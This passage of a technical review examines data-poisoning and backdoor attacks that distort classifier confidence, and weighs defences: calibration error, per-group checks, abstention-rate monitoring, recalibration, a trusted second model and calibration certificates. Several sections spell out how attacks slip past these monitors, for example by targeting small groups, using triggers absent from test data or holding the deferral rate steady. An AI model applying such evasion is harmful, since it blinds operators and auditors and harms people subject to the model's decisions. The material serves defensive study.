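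| OOD attacks (BATOD; latent-class attack) | Training that plants a trigger, or training data alone | Raises or lowers familiarity | Inputs with a trigger, or one undeclared class | Latent-class attack: accuracy on known classes falls by 0.5 to 1.4 points | OOD detection (BATOD only) | A search for confident regions far from the known classes |
| Conformal poisoning (Li, Chen and colleagues) | Up to 8% of training images | Enlarges or shrinks prediction sets | Chosen inputs | A chart of label agreement for one setup | Size of prediction sets | Three training defences; voting and looser cut-offs in other studies |
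| Forced abstention (Lorenz and colleagues) | Training data or the loss | Makes certificates fail | Inputs with a trigger | At most 2.6% of labels change in one version; many change in most others | Abstention | Pruning, two backdoor detectors |

Attackers who control the loss can distort confidence on chosen inputs and still keep most labels, as Mirage and one version of forced abstention do. Attackers who control only the training data can shift every score while changing no more labels than retraining would. Targeting chosen inputs is harder for them, and the data-only version of forced abstention changed most labels on triggered images. The conformal attack may be an exception, because it needs only altered training images and its one chart shows high label agreement.

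Most of these attacks make a system too cautious. Only the temperature, OOD and conformal attacks can also make it act too readily, which is the more dangerous failure when errors have serious consequences. No experiment in the table tests deleting training examples, although that is the simplest way to raise confidence by changing the data.

The studies also measured scores more often than consequences. Only the heartbeat test and the forced-abstention experiments counted how many cases would go to a fallback.

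Most of the defences come from research on attacks that change labels. They test for an unusual update, an unnatural input or a pattern that sends every input to one class. An attack on confidence may leave none of these signs, but it does distort the confidence scores, which calibration checks examine directly.

### ECE on a clean test set

Calibration error on a clean test set should reveal attacks that shift nearly every score in the same direction, such as the federated attack and random label flips. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, signed ECE had a standard deviation of 0.35 to 1.05 percentage points across clean runs, depending on the dataset. Attackers who trained at a temperature of 5 moved signed ECE by 8 to 23 points. An alarm should respond to changes in either direction, because some low-temperature attacks reduced ECE.

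Attacks on a small group hardly affect overall ECE. Suppose a group makes up 1% of inputs, and the model is 95% accurate on it but reports a confidence of 0.60. The gap is 0.35, so the group adds at most 0.0035 to ECE. If the model is also 95% accurate overall, an operator would need about 15,500 labelled examples for a shift of that size in signed ECE to equal two standard errors. The operator would also need to know the clean model's signed ECE just as precisely, but clean runs in the federated experiments varied by at least 0.0035.

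Unsigned ECE is even noisier. At 95% accuracy, the measured accuracy in a bin of 100 examples has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model tested on ten such bins would show an ECE of about 0.017 by chance, five times what the group can add.

ECE can't reveal miscalibration on triggered inputs if the test set contains none, however large the set is. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that good calibration on clean web pages didn't carry over to pages where they had planted comments. ECE also doesn't detect failed certificates or a poisoned conformal calibration set, because neither has to change the model's confidence. For conformal systems, the equivalent check is to measure coverage on trusted examples.

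### Calibration by group

Measuring calibration separately for each group stops the rest of the data from diluting one group's error. It could catch Mirage, label flips confined to one group, and conformal attacks that lower coverage for particular people. It won't find a trigger unless the test data contain it.

Choosing the groups is the difficult part. Suppose a lender records ten attributes with four values each. Pairs of attributes define 720 groups, and the auditor has 50 labelled examples from each. In the targeted group, the model labels 47 of the 50 correctly.

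If the attacked model reports a confidence of 0.60, the attack is obvious, because a model that is right 60% of the time would get 47 or more of 50 predictions correct in only about one group in 20 million. The attack is harder to detect if it lowers confidence only to 0.79, just below a deferral threshold of 0.8. A well-calibrated model reporting 0.79 would do as well in about one group in 280, so among 720 such groups, two or three would look equally suspicious by chance.

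Narrower groups make the search harder. Combining three attributes, as in the credit test of Mirage, gives 7,680 groups, each with fewer examples. An attacker could also define the group by something the auditor doesn't record.

### Changes in the abstention rate

An operator needs no labels to track the share of inputs the system defers. This check uses live inputs, so it could detect a trigger once an attacker starts using it. It could also reveal the federated attack, label flips that push scores across the threshold, and conformal attacks that enlarge the prediction sets for many inputs.

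Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and normally defers 20% of them. The daily rate has a standard error of 0.4 points. If an attack makes the system defer every input from a group that accounts for 1% of the total, the rate rises by at most 1 point. Monitoring could detect that within days if nothing else changed, but a new camera or a weaker economy could easily move the rate by as much. Tracking the rate within each group would show a much larger jump. A trigger on ten inputs a day would move the overall rate by at most 0.1 points.

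The check needs a record from before the attack, so it doesn't work on a model that was poisoned from the start and has no clean predecessor. It also fails when the operator always defers the lowest-scoring 20%, because the deferral rate is then always 20%. Even with a fixed threshold, an attacker could keep the rate steady by raising some scores above the threshold and lowering an equal number below it.

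### Recalibration on trusted data

Recalibrating on trusted labels can repair the damage from some attacks without detecting them. In the ideal case, it fully corrects the effect of flipped training labels, and recomputing a conformal cut-off on trusted examples undoes poisoning of the calibration set. Recalibration only partly repairs the damage from the federated attack, because no single temperature suits every input. The fitted temperature can also be a warning sign if it is far from the values fitted for earlier versions of the model.

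A single temperature fitted to all inputs can't repair an attack on 1% of them, because the other 99% largely determine its value. Fitting one temperature per group would help, but only for groups the operator has thought of. Neither method can correct the confidence on triggered inputs, because the calibration data contain none. Changing the temperature also can't fix failed certificates, which don't depend on it.

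Obadinma and colleagues propose compression scaling, a defense designed for attacks on confidence. It maps low scores into a higher, narrower range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and that attacks do most harm by lowering confidence. In their tests against altered inputs, the attacks remained highly effective.

The method could also create the opposite problem. If it maps scores between 0.5 and 1 linearly onto the range from 0.8 to 1, an input with a true confidence of 0.70 gets 0.88. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would then act on inputs it should defer.

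### A second model trained on trusted data

An operator could train a second model on trusted data, run both models on the same inputs and compare their scores. The comparison needs no labels and works on live inputs. It could in principle catch every attack in the table if the operator compares the output that the system acts on, such as the prediction set or the certificate.

The comparison can also find a targeted group that nobody thought to test. Suppose the differences in confidence between two clean models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an attack lowers confidence by 0.35 on 100 of 10,000 inputs. About 50 of the attacked inputs would then receive confidences at least 0.35 lower than in the trusted model, compared with about two of the others. The operator could look for what the flagged inputs have in common. Real differences probably fit a bell curve less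 well, because clean networks often disagree about inputs near the boundary between classes.

The second model needs to be about as good as the first. If it were trained on much less data, it would probably be less confident on rare kinds of input, and this lower confidence could hide an attack that reduces the first model's confidence on the same inputs. An operator with enough trusted data to avoid this problem could deploy the second model instead. The comparison is therefore most useful to an outside auditor, or to an operator whose trusted data cover only part of the task.

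### Why trusted data are scarce and alarms unreliable

All these checks except the abstention rate need data that the attacker couldn't reach. Setting aside part of the training pool isn't enough, since it may contain the same poison. Independent labels cost money, and some arrive late. A lender, for example, may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

Calibration is also harder to check in federated systems. Lee and colleagues point out that each client's validation set may be small and unlike the inputs the shared model will receive. Clients also differ so much that it is hard to define normal confidence. The model changes every round, so the operator would have to repeat the check each time.

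Trusted data also go out of date. An operator who never refreshes them tests the model on old conditions, but adding recent examples may let poison in. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing on data from several periods and populations, because a tolerance chosen on one dataset may fail on another.

Drift can look like an attack. If a model predicts with 0.90 confidence that borrowers will repay, but only 85% do once a recession starts, the model becomes overconfident by 5 points. An attack that used a training temperature of 2 shifted signed ECE on CIFAR-10 by about the same amount.

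Changes in training can have a larger effect. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary CIFAR-10 models with models trained to resist altered images. With no attack on either, calibration error was 3.1% for the ordinary models and 20.7% for the resistant ones. Switching to the safer training method would therefore set off almost any alarm based on calibration error.

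Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are poisoned, and an auditor's test catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The test flags nine poisoned models and about 50 clean ones.

Emde and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit monitoring by disturbing a working model's calibration so that the operator takes it out of service. They say that operators of safety-critical systems regularly monitor calibration, whereas Lee and colleagues say that deployed systems are typically monitored only for accuracy or loss. Neither paper gives figures, so it is unclear how many operators would notice even a large shift in calibration.

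### Certificates for calibration

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on how far an attack can damage calibration. Emde and colleagues start with a classifier that has two guarantees for each input. No change below a certain size can alter the label, and the confidence must stay between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. They measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Over $N$ predictions, the worst possible score is

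$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

An attacker maximizes the sum of squared errors by pushing the model's confidence to its lower limit on every right answer and to its upper limit on every wrong one. If the limits are 0.70 and 0.95 for a right answer, it contributes (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 to the sum. A wrong answer with limits of 0.40 and 0.80 contributes 0.80² = 0.64.

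The worst ECE is harder to find, because changing a score can also move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search over both the scores and the bins, but solve the problem only approximately, so their limit is an estimate.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, calculate a limit for each confidence bin in models that classify medical images. For changes of size up to $R$, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in bin $m$ should be at most

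$$\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2 n_m}} + L_m R$$

The first term is the gap on clean validation images. The second allows for sampling error with $n_m$ images and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$ of 5%. The third uses $L_m$, an estimate of how quickly confidence can change as the image changes. The limit applies only to images whose confidence is far enough inside the bin that the change can't move it out.

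The sampling term alone is 0.136 for a bin of 100 images, and reducing it to 0.03 takes about 2,050 images. In tests on eight datasets with two small vision transformers, the limit held for 90% to 99% of bins under five kinds of altered input. But it differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, so the limit would often be very high even when the actual error was low. For a ResNet-18 network, the limit held for at least 95% of bins on those datasets, but for only 23% to 57% of bins on three datasets where the test images differed from the validation images.

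The limit is also less strict than "certificate" implies. Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L_m$ from how steeply confidence changes at each original image, but it may change faster nearby. Their sampling term also doesn't account for labels that flip under attack, although this matters less for attacks designed to keep labels fixed.

Neither method protects against poisoned training, because both start from the finished model and limit only the effect of later changes to its inputs. If Mirage has already lowered a group's confidence, the certificate can only show that the distorted scores are stable. Backdoor triggers can also be much larger than the changes these methods allow. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, turning a black 4-by-4-pixel patch white is a change of size 4, while Fillioux and colleagues set $R$ to 0.1. The certified conformal methods cover poisoned data, but they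 guarantee prediction sets rather than calibrated confidence.

### Standards, law and deployed systems

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) present the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. For predictive systems, they distinguish three goals: disrupting access to a system, making it misperform, and extracting private information. They mention confidence as something an attacker can obtain by querying a model, but their index of attack classes has no entry for calibration. Flooding reviewers with deferred cases fits the first goal. Overconfidence fits the second less well, because the definition refers to predictions that serve the attacker, and the description of backdoors assumes that a trigger causes misclassification.

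Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate. Providers must declare accuracy metrics, but the article doesn't require calibration. Its security provision concerns unauthorised third parties, so it doesn't obviously cover an owner who lowers confidence scores on purpose.

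The evidence for the seven attacks comes from experiments, not from deployed systems. A lack of reported incidents would be only weak evidence that no such attacks have occurred, because an operator who monitors only accuracy would probably not notice one.
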